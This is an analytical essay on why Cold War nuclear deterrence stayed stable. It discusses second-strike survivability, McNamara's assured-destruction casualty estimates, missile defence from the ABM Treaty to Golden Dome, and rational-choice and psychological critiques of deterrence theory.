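# The structural conditions of stable nuclear deterrence in the Cold War

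## What nuclear deterrence is and what stability means

Nuclear deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, so that the adversary expects to lose more than it would gain. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it from the 1950s until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. For much of that time each could have destroyed the other, and neither attacked. Much of the vocabulary of deterrence comes from a small group of American strategists who wrote around 1960, including the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated deterrence as a kind of bargaining. Two enemies who can ruin each other want opposite things, but they share an interest in avoiding war. A deterrent threat depends on that shared interest, and it succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out.

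A government deters by *denial* when it convinces an adversary that an attack would fail, which enough anti-tank guns along a border may do. It deters by *punishment* when it threatens a loss that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. The Soviet Union could destroy Chicago, for example, but the United States would destroy Moscow the same day. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* presents the distinction as part of the work of the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder tried to combine preventing an attack and defending against one in a single theory.

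Nuclear deterrence rested mainly on punishment, because denial could do little to protect cities. Schelling imagined an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb. He called the prospect discouraging and doubted that the United States could do even that well. But a defence that reliably saved a large fraction of the bomber force might be more than enough, because the surviving bombers could retaliate.

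A *first strike* is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A *second strike* is retaliation by the forces that survive. For example, one country might bomb the other's airfields in a first strike, and the victim's submarines might then fire their missiles in a second strike. Strategists call a force *secure* if it can reliably retaliate after a first strike.

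*Counterforce* targeting aims at the adversary's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, and *countervalue* targeting aims at what the adversary values, especially cities and industry. The same warhead is counterforce when aimed at a missile silo and countervalue when aimed at Leningrad. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) traces the disagreement over which to target to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie expected atomic bombs to fall on cities and thought that the ability to retaliate in kind would avert war. William Borden expected a duel between air bases, in which the side that struck first at the enemy's bombers could win and leave the cities for later. Borden had identified the central danger of the nuclear age, which was that an enemy could destroy nuclear forces on the ground, and Brodie had identified the ability to retaliate as the main remedy.

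### The balance from 1945 to 1991

At first only the United States had atomic bombs. It kept a large lead after the first Soviet test in 1949, with 428 weapons to 25 in 1951 and 1,169 to 120 in 1953, by Colby and Gerson's figures. It stayed well ahead into the 1960s, but both sides' forces were vulnerable, and American bombers were concentrated on a few bases. Both countries then put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, where they were much harder to destroy. By the late 1960s each had *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict a set level of damage on the attacker's society (American officials quantified that level). When both sides have this ability, the situation is called *mutual assured destruction*. It lasted until the end of the Cold War.

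Sources disagree about when deterrence became mutual and stable. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates the American monopoly to 1945–1952, a "delicate balance" to 1953–1961, American superiority to 1962–1967 and mutual deterrence from 1968. It marks as uncertain when that last period ended and whether the balance became delicate again around 1985. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, judges that American superiority was still overwhelming in 1963, and perhaps still militarily useful, and that the two sides reached stability only through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Counting all Soviet bombs gives an earlier date than counting only those that would have survived an American first strike. The second number was always an estimate, since only a war could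 have tested it.

### What stability means

Schelling explained in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the word "stability" came from elementary physics. A stable equilibrium, like that of a marble at the bottom of a bowl, recovers after a disturbance, while an unstable one, like that of a pencil balanced on its point, quickly falls apart. Strategists called an unstable equilibrium "delicate". In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research institute RAND, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued against the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. He wrote that deterrence in the 1960s would be neither inevitable nor impossible, and that it would take sustained effort.

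Equal forces alone do not make a balance stable. Schelling's example was the gunfight of the American West. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first and to suspect that the other was thinking the same. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have gained by drawing first. For the same reason, the deterrent value of a force depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may deter as well as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving, since about 200 would be left to retaliate in either case.

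It also led Schelling to the counterintuitive conclusion that a weapon that can only kill civilians is defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to fire first. He saw more danger in weapons that can destroy the enemy's missiles and bombers, since they are most useful when fired early. He suggested that Americans should perhaps not even want a monopoly on undetectable missile submarines, because a Soviet leadership confident in its own submarines would have one less motive to attack.

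*Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis has a reason to strike first out of fear of being struck. Two countries that keep all their missiles in undetectable submarines come close to it, while two that keep all their bombers in the open are far from it. Crisis stability also depends on human factors such as panic, bad advice and poor communication. According to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Cold War analysts could not quantify these, so they built their mathematical models around factors they could quantify, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Karpavičiūtė (2019), in *Strategic Stability*, uses the term first-strike stability for the part that depends on each side's ability to retaliate. Acton considers first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability.

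*Strategic stability*, in its narrow sense, is crisis stability together with the absence of strong incentives to build more weapons. It was lacking in early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton counts the fear this caused among the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. He sees arms races and crises that escalate to war as the same problem on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, disperse them within days, move them abroad within months or build more of them over years.

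The two parts of strategic stability can conflict. Schelling illustrated this with a simple calculation. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200. If it has 400, the attacker must destroy three quarters of them, which takes two shots at each, or more than 800 missiles. If it has 800, the attacker needs three shots at each, or more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides therefore make a disarming strike harder, so a treaty that cut both sides to low numbers might make one easier. Schelling warned that the calculation was far too simple to be an argument for arms races.

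Governments also use the phrase "strategic stability" much more loosely. Acton reports three usages collected by Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator. Besides the narrow one, it can mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states or, most broadly, a world or region in which states live in peace and harmony. Washington and Moscow first agreed on a text containing the term in June 1990, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), but they disagreed about what followed from it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each government used the idea in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) to justify what it already wanted, and that the 1991 treaty embodied the American conception rather than a real compromise.

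Critics of the narrow sense object that wars have political causes and that the design of missile forces rarely determines whether one breaks out. Acton agrees, but replies that if relations collapse for any reason, it still matters whether either side feels pressed to fire first. He also notes that some American strategists accepted a somewhat higher risk of Soviet pre-emption because they believed that an ability to limit damage by striking first would help deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If "instability" covers every motive for using nuclear weapons, he argues, we cannot ask whether that was a good trade. This seems a good reason to prefer the narrow sense, as long as nobody mistakes a stable balance for good relations. Gavin points out that the superpowers settled their main quarrels in Europe in 1963, before the balance was stable by his dating, and that détente collapsed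 after it had become stable.

### A simple condition for deterrence

The logic of punishment fits in one line. The line is a teaching device, since nobody can measure most of what goes into it. A threat of retaliation deters an attack when

s × w × a × L > G

where

- s is the chance that enough of the victim's forces survive the first strike,
- w is the chance that the victim then chooses to retaliate,
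- a is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker,
- L is the loss that retaliation would cause, as the attacker values it,
- G is what the attacker expects to gain.

The left side is the attacker's expected loss. All five numbers are the attacker's own estimates, because the attacker makes the decision. Even an excellent hidden force doesn't help the victim if the attacker believes it is weak.

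Suppose the gain is 1 and the loss is 100, with s = 0.9 and w = 0.5. If the victim is certain to know who attacked, a = 1 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 100 = 45. This is forty-five times the gain, so the threat deters. It would deter even if the victim were quite irresolute: with w = 0.02, the expected loss would be 1.8, which is still greater than the gain.

If a, the chance of identification, falls to 0.01 and the other values stay the same, the expected loss is 0.45, less than half the gain, so the attack is worthwhile. The break-even chance is about 2.2%. Even if better forces and firmer resolve raised s and w to 1, the expected loss at a = 0.01 would only equal the gain of 1. Because the terms are multiplied, a value near zero in one can offset almost any strength in the others.

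This calculation leaves out some of the ways a nuclear war could start. It compares attacking with a peace that involves no losses, but a frightened government does not see its choice that way. Suppose, in the case with a = 1, that the attacker believes there is an even chance that the other side is about to strike, causing a loss of 100. Waiting now has an expected loss of 50. If attacking would prevent that strike, its expected loss is 45 minus the gain of 1, or 44. Attacking is now the better choice, even though the inequality still holds. Schelling concluded that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an adversary who holds back. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether such fears could reinforce each other and trap two rational players.

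*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* includes a rough measure of this danger. Each side's penalty for waiting is the extra damage it suffers if it lets the other strike first, and multiplying the two penalties gives the level of instability. If either side's forces are secure, the other gains nothing by striking first, and the product drops to about zero. The measure therefore understates the danger when only one side could gain from a first strike. The years of American superiority from 1962 count as stable because the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from striking first, even though the United States did and the Cuban missile crisis happened in that period.

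The inequality also leaves out accidents and misreadings. A faulty radar or a misjudged military exercise can lead to a launch by people who never weighed what they would gain from it.

Explanations of why the standoff held point to eight conditions, each of which relates to a term of the inequality or to one of the factors outside it.

- Populations and territory that the other side could hold hostage make a large L possible.
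- Leaders who wanted to survive, and could weigh costs, also matter for L, since a loss deters only as far as the attacker minds it.
- Forces that could outlast a first strike raise s. They also ease the fear of being struck first.
- The ability to trace a launch determines a.
- Mutual knowledge of arsenals brings the attacker's estimate of s closer to the truth, and it can show each side that the other is not preparing an attack.
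- Believable threats raise w.
- Channels for signalling reduce the danger of accident and misreading.
- A small number of players keeps a high, because there are few suspects, and it leaves fewer pairs of governments to misread each other. Schelling mentions a case studied by the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns, in which a third party provokes a war between two others through an attack whose author they cannot identify.

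## Cities and territory as hostages

The loss L in the inequality could be very large because a territorial state keeps most of what it values in places that appear on any map. A government can hide its submarines but not a city like Leningrad, or the steelworks and ministries that keep the country running. Soviet procedures provided for temporary evacuation, with a buffer zone 8 nautical miles wide around each major city. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran et al., 2001) describes a 1979 study in which a Pentagon contractor examined what it would take to target the evacuees as well. The United States would have had to find them first, and might have had to divert warheads from industrial targets.

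Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Rulers once guaranteed treaties by sending relatives to live at each other's courts. Each ruler could hurt the other's relatives but had no reason to while the other kept the bargain. Long-range missiles create the same relationship without a physical exchange of people. A hostage is useful only while alive, which became the argument for sparing cities at the start of a war. The arrangement also fails if a side can rescue its own hostages, which became the argument against defending cities.

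The comparison also explains Schelling's preference for weapons that can hit only cities, since they threaten the hostages but not the other side's retaliatory force. He admitted that this challenged the disarmament tradition, because it gave "inhumane" weapons a kind of virtue. It also meant that two enemies could cooperate to make each other's retaliatory forces safer without either disarming.

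### How much destruction was enough

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify L. In a memorandum to President Kennedy in November 1962, he conceded that nobody knew precisely how much destruction would deter. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two thirds of industrial capacity would be enough. He later lowered the standard to 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry.

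His staff calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. McKinzie and colleagues reprint the rows below, which assume limited fallout protection. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
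| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 30,000 |

The curve flattens because the attacker aims at the largest cities first. Each further warhead goes to a smaller place, and beyond about 850 warheads the targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industry is more concentrated than population, so the curve for industrial damage flattens sooner. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads destroys only another 3 percent of industry.

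Larger bombs also bring diminishing returns. Blast spreads in three dimensions while a city lies flat, so the area destroyed grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield. A one-megaton bomb has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton bomb but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Planners therefore counted in "equivalent megatons", which correct for this, and they estimated that the damage curve began to flatten at about 400 equivalent megatons.

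The figures varied between versions. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) claimed that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which is more people and less industry than in the table. He added that American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times as many.

McKinzie and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, repeated the exercise with 1999 population data. They drew circles with a nine-kilometre radius around the densest places and counted how many it took to cover a quarter of each country's people, allowing one 475-kiloton warhead per circle. It took 51 for Russia, 124 for the United States and 368 for China. The totals are so low partly because Russia has fewer people than the Soviet Union had, and partly because the method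 treats everyone inside a circle as a victim of mass fires. The second assumption makes a large difference. For an attack by a single American submarine with 192 such warheads, their fire model gave 54 million deaths, while a cautious model with everybody inside reinforced-concrete buildings gave 18 million, which is still about 12 percent of Russia's population.

### What the war plans aimed at

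American forces would have fought a different war from the one the assured-destruction standard implied. Planners finished the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, near the end of Eisenhower's presidency. As McKinzie and colleagues recount, it would have struck every large city in the Communist world, some with ten bombs each. The plan came with a prediction of 360 to 525 million casualties, and such an attack would have left no hostages to bargain over.

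Most of the warheads, however, had military targets. A table attached to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) assigned targets to the forces expected by mid-1967. Of 4,364 warheads, 510 (12 percent) were for urban and industrial targets, about 1,500 for intercontinental missile sites, and nearly 1,000 for suppressing air defences.

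McNamara briefly went further and proposed leaving cities out of the opening attack, a doctrine known as "no-cities" that he made public in a speech in June 1962. The United States would strike Soviet military forces but hold back enough missiles to destroy Soviet cities later, giving Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. Pentagon estimates from that February suggest why this was attractive. If the Soviet Union struck first at both cities and military targets, 75 million Americans and 115 million West Europeans would die. If it struck only military targets, and used air bursts against the softer ones, the figures fell to 25 million and 15 million. When the scenario had the Soviet Union sparing cities, the planners kept the newest missiles for Polaris submarines in reserve for "war termination bargaining". Those missiles could have killed another 30 to 35 million people.

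The lower figures depended on Soviet cooperation. If Soviet planners chose ground bursts, which produce far more fallout, 56 million Americans would die even if no city were targeted. McKinzie and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated an American attack on Russian nuclear forces alone. The simulated attack used about 1,300 warheads and killed 8 to 12 million people. Survivors of such an attack might not realize that the attacker had tried to spare them.

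In *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon gives two other reasons why McNamara gave up the doctrine. Every addition to the force aimed at Soviet weapons would prompt the Soviet Union to build more of them, so there was no upper limit on the force required. Many important military targets, including command centres, were also presumably in or near cities.

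### Was the standard only a budgeting device?

Assured destruction had an upper limit, which was useful to Secretary of Defense McNamara because the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles. He chose 1,000. Krepon cites McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, as saying that Congress would find this number acceptably large and that McNamara could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. Critics conclude that "unacceptable damage" was a way to hold down the budget and had little to do with what deterred Moscow.

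The documents mostly support them about the numbers. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the standard quotes Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, formerly of McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, who called it a "judgment" that the Secretary had reached and others had accepted. The calculations used Soviet census data, bomb yields and the bend in a curve, but did not estimate what Soviet leaders feared.

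The hostage argument survives this criticism because it requires only that the loss be larger than the gain. If 100 warheads would have deterred as well as 400, McNamara set his standard too high and the United States overpaid. Missiles not needed to threaten cities could also be aimed at silos, giving the Soviet Union cause for alarm. A standard that was too low would have been worse, and nobody could rule that out by counting casualties, because deterrence depended on whether Soviet leaders minded losing what McNamara counted.

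### Minimum deterrence

*Minimum deterrence* is the view that a small, secure force able to destroy some of an adversary's cities is enough. Britain and France came closer to it than either superpower. For much of the Cold War, British planners asked whether their submarines could destroy Moscow, a test that officials called the Moscow criterion. France relied on what its strategists called deterrence of the strong by the weak. General Pierre Gallois, one of its main theorists, argued that France needed only enough force to do the Soviet Union more damage than conquering France would be worth, not enough to destroy it. In the inequality, G is smaller for a medium-sized country because the country is a smaller prize, so L can be smaller too.

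The exchange of hostages was still very unequal. By McKinzie and colleagues' method, 19 warheads would cover a quarter of Britain's population, and 25 would cover a quarter of France's.

McKinzie and colleagues recommended that the United States cut its arsenal to a few hundred survivable warheads. The main drawback of a small force is that it has few warheads to spare. It gives a government few options besides destroying cities, and a first strike or missile defences can remove most of the threat it poses. When the Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow, Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads for its Polaris missiles, to keep threatening that one city.

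### Why defending cities could be destabilizing

Missile defences can save lives, but they can also weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 100. If the country fires everything, 900 arrive and the defence hardly matters. If the rival strikes first and destroys 850, the country has 150 left, of which only 50 arrive. The defence is therefore worth most to the side that strikes first, because it then faces a weakened retaliation. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, call it a paradox that each side has to accept the other's ability to destroy it in order to reduce the risk of war.

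The second objection, the cost-exchange argument, compares what the defender pays to stop one more warhead with what the attacker pays to get one more through. If interceptors cost more than the warheads and decoys that defeat them, the attacker can cancel each improvement for less than the defender spent on it. More warheads can cancel the benefit of even the simplest defence, fallout shelters. In McNamara's calculations, a nationwide Soviet shelter programme cut the deaths caused by 400 warheads from 68 million to 51 million, but 800 warheads raised them to 74 million. An attacker also has to plan years ahead against a defence of unknown quality, and may build more than it turns out to need.

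Both governments were moving in this direction in the 1960s. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow among the events forcing a decision on an American one, Nike-X. In another memorandum to Johnson, on forces for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara recommended missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads, which would give any defence more to stop. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he persuaded Johnson to raise missile defence with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at their 1967 summit. McNamara later said Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not.

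The two governments nevertheless signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the Johnson and Nixon administrations had concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible, and that the United States would do better to negotiate away Soviet reasons to strike first or build more missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. It allowed each side two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 challenged the idea behind the treaty by proposing to intercept Soviet missiles from space, but the treaty remained in force after the Cold War ended. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's.

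### Golden Dome

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 returned to the larger ambition. It called for defences against all missile attacks, including those by Russia and China, under a programme now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that 7,800 interceptors in orbit account for more than 60 percent of this and could engage only ten targets at once. That is over $70 billion for each target in a single salvo, though the constellation could also engage later salvos. Russia could launch far more than ten missiles together, and the budget office expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the system.

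The programme under way is more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion and described two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect national leaders against a surprise attack and the country against a "rogue" state. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. On 30 November, Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed a report that officials had dropped several companies from parts of the competition to build space-based interceptors after poor results at its first milestone. Funding is also uncertain. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that a further $18 billion was unlikely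 to come through, though DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that work was continuing in November with money already committed.

The first stage should do little to disturb the exchange of hostages. The system could not save American cities from a large Russian strike, and protecting leaders from a surprise attack preserves the ability to retaliate, which Schelling would have welcomed. Russian officials worry about how far the effort will expand. The Congressional Research Service notes that they regard American missile defence as open-ended, and that in May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused Washington of using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate.

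Marc Berkowitz, an American assistant defense secretary, rejected the hostage argument in Senate testimony in April 2026, saying that stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation." According to The Washington Times (2026), he argued that Russia and China have long built their own defences, that their complaints are an attempt to keep Americans open to coercion, and that a defence would save lives if deterrence failed. He is right that Moscow never followed the theory, as Kosygin's answer and the interceptors around the Soviet capital suggest. But whether or not Russian leaders accept the theory, the arms-race prediction depends only on their fearing that their retaliation might not get through.

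### Weapons built to get past defences

The Soviet Union had already responded to that fear in the 1960s with the fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. American radars faced north because missiles from the Soviet Union would come over the Arctic. A warhead in orbit could travel about 30,000 kilometres the long way round and arrive from the south. Wright and Fetter (2026) write in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that the Soviet Union declared the system operational in 1968 and that a south-facing radar in Florida began operating the next year. The Soviet Union started dismantling the system in 1982. Wright and Fetter give much of the credit to the ABM Treaty, which removed a key reason for having the weapon, and to a ban in the unratified SALT II treaty.

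Interest in attack routes that avoid missile defences returned after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2018 President Putin showed an animation of a new missile, Sarmat, attacking over the South Pole, and in 2021 China tested an orbital system that released a glide vehicle. Wright and Fetter don't think that such weapons change much. A weapon flying at an altitude of about 120 kilometres could pass beneath current American interceptors, whose heat sensors do not work that low. But a missile could deliver only a third to a half of its normal payload this way. If the payload falls to a third and every warhead gets through, more warheads reach their targets than in an ordinary attack only when the defence would stop more than two thirds of ordinary warheads.

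A weapon that reliably gets past defences can restore confidence in retaliation and reduce the pressure to build more missiles. But Wright and Fetter see a danger of surprise attack. If an attacker could disguise orbiting warheads as satellites, it might kill the American leadership with a few minutes' warning, using five warheads, or ten to allow for failures.

Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile, carries less of that danger. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, estimate from videos and photographs that it is about 9.5 metres long and flies below the speed of sound. In theory, it could stay in the air for days and approach from undefended directions. More than a dozen test launches failed before 2020, and an accident in 2019 killed at least five scientists. Russia later claimed a flight of 14,000 kilometres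 in 15 hours, and Norwegian officials confirmed that a test had taken place and that the missile had flown much further than before.

At that speed the missile would take many hours to reach the United States, which fits unofficial Russian military commentators' description of it as a "revenge" weapon. Hecla and Kemp caution that a missile able to loiter and then strike at a set time could also take part in a first strike. Russian publications present it as an answer to American missile defences, and Russian media date the programme to 2001, the year the United States announced it would leave the ABM Treaty.

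## Leaders who valued survival and could weigh costs

Threatening to destroy a city deters only if the people who decide on war care about losing it. American strategists of the early Cold War assumed that they would. According to *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era* (Payne, 2021), these strategists expected "sensible" leaders in Washington and Moscow to see no goal as worth the risk of nuclear retaliation, unless the nation's existence was already in danger. Payne, an American strategist, considers this picture too narrow for a world of adversaries with very different outlooks. Other critics say it makes leaders too rational, but deterrence can work on people much less rational than those in the theorists' models.

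### How much deterrence asks of an adversary

The requirements run from weak to strong:

- The adversary values something that the deterring side can destroy.
- It connects the punishment with its own act, so it expects to escape harm by holding back.
- It controls its own forces, so they stay put when it decides against an attack.
- It calculates consistently, which means that it ranks all outcomes in a stable order, estimates their chances and picks the act with the best expected result.

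A dog that has touched an electric fence keeps away from it without calculating anything. It only needs to dislike pain, connect the pain with the fence and control its movements.

Even the weakest requirement is open to argument, because leaders may value their own rule more than their citizens. American officials came to suspect this of the Soviet leadership. Payne dates the open shift in declared policy to the mid-1970s. The "countervailing" strategy of 1980 put more weight on threatening the Soviet leaders' armed forces and means of control, and by the mid-1980s the US government had rejected threats against Soviet society as immoral and not credible enough.

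Consistent calculation matters less because nuclear retaliation would be so destructive that a leader could miscalculate badly and still expect to lose more than he gained by attacking. In the earlier example, an attacker stands to gain 1 and has an expected loss of 45. If he underestimates the loss tenfold, he still expects to lose 4.5, which is more than the gain. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that it takes little rationality to see that a nuclear war would be ruinous.

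The margin for error disappears when a leader convinces himself that the victim will not retaliate, or when he fears being attacked himself. In the first case he puts the probability of retaliation at zero, so the size of the other factors no longer matters. In the second, the expected losses from striking and waiting can be close. They were 44 and 50 in the example of the frightened attacker, so an error of 15 percent could reverse the choice. Careful calculation is therefore most necessary in a crisis, when leaders are tired and short of information.

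### Is the theory consistent?

Rational-choice theorists set a low bar for calling a leader "rational". Frank Zagare, an American political scientist, uses the term *instrumental rationality* for an actor who has consistent preferences and chooses whatever he believes will serve them, even if those preferences are monstrous or his beliefs are mistaken. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), by Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, argues that the theory predicts what leaders do and does not describe how they think. Its predictions can therefore be correct even if no leader ever multiplies the probability of a loss by its size.

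Zagare objected that the classical theory fails even on these terms. Suppose a nuclear attack has just destroyed a country's cities. Its submarines can still fire, but that would bring nobody back and might provoke another salvo. If the country values its situation at −100 without retaliating and −105 after retaliating, a rational government holds its fire. A rational attacker foresees this and ignores the threat of retaliation. Zagare therefore argued that classical theorists could not consistently hold that both sides were rational, that both considered nuclear war the worst outcome, and that threats of nuclear war kept the peace.

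Game theorists test such threats by asking whether the plan behind them is *subgame perfect*, meaning that each step would still be the best choice when the time came to take it. Zagare and the mathematician D. Marc Kilgour rebuilt the theory on this test in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). They call a threat credible only if the side making it would really prefer carrying it out to giving way. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that the adversary believe the threat.

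One of their models has three moves. A challenger accepts the status quo or demands a change. If it makes a demand, the defender gives way or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. The invented values below illustrate two versions of the game. In both, each side knows the other's preferences.

| Outcome | Cautious challenger | Timid defender | Desperate challenger | Resolute defender |
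|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Defender gives way | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Challenger backs down | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The timid defender would rather give way than fight, so its threat is not credible in Zagare and Kilgour's sense. But it can safely resist, because it knows that the cautious challenger would back down at the last move. A demand would leave the challenger with 2 instead of 5, so it makes none, and deterrence works without a credible threat.

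The desperate challenger knows that the resolute defender would fight, but it attacks anyway because it values war at 4 and the status quo at only 3. A credible threat is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Zagare concludes the same about an advantage in power, which makes war worse for the weaker side but cannot guarantee peace if that side finds the status quo even worse. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although its leaders knew that American industry was much larger.

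This criticism of the theory is sound, and it draws attention to how tolerable each side finds the existing peace, which missile counts leave out. It matters less for nuclear deterrence in practice, because an attacker would have to be almost certain that the victim would coolly decline to retaliate. With the values used earlier, a 2 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter.

### Would people retaliate for nothing?

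Experiments give some reason to expect people to take revenge even when they gain nothing from it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), had 240 students play a game for real money in groups of four. Each player could keep money or put it into a common project, and could then pay to reduce another player's earnings. The groups changed after every round and no two players met twice, so punishing someone could not bring the punisher better treatment later. Even so, 84 percent punished at least once, mostly players who had contributed less than the others.

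In *"Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It"* (2017), the political scientists Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi applied this kind of finding to nuclear strategy, arguing that the desire for revenge makes a second strike believable where self-interest does not. A nuclear war is very different from a dispute over a few coins, and a shattered government might be too stunned to act, but an attacker could not safely assume it would hold back.

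Surveys have tested whether Americans would support using nuclear weapons first. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), asked a national sample about destroying a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional missiles each had a 90 percent chance of success, about one respondent in five preferred the nuclear option. When the conventional missiles' chance of success fell to 45 percent, about half did.

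Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) then described a hypothetical war with Iran and asked respondents to choose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 percent preferred the strike. When the strike would kill two million civilians, about 48 percent still preferred it. In both cases, close to 60 percent said they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it.

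Neither survey described an enemy who could retaliate, so they provide little evidence about how people weigh their own survival. They do suggest that moral horror alone is a weak restraint, at least among people answering a questionnaire. Officials may respond differently. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

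### Misperception and wishful thinking

Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made the best-known psychological case against rational deterrence theory in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Some of the errors they describe come from ordinary mental shortcuts, as when a government fits ambiguous news to what it already expects. Others come from need, as when a leader who feels he must act looks for reasons to believe the action will succeed. Psychologists call this *motivated bias*.

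Lebow's example was Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The military government, in trouble at home and needing a success, persuaded itself that Britain would not fight for the islands. Stein examined Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was militarily stronger, but he considered the loss of Sinai intolerable and planned a limited war designed to limit the effect of Israel's advantages.

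The Argentine case exposes a weakness in the inequality used earlier, which treats the attacker's gain and the chance of retaliation as independent. A desperate government may come to value the gain more and, for that reason, judge retaliation less likely. A stronger warning may not help, since officials who need to disbelieve it will find reasons to dismiss it.

Achen and Snidal replied that such studies pick out crises in which deterrence had already failed. Successful deterrence usually produces no crisis to study, so the cases cannot show how often it fails. Argentina also risked only a garrison and some ships, whereas a Soviet attack on the United States would have risked Moscow. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982, but hardly anyone expected it to use them over the Falklands. Leaders would need to engage in much more wishful thinking to overlook the risk of losing a capital than the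 risk of losing an island. The nuclear crises are a better test, and three leaders seem at first not to fit the assumption that leaders want to survive.

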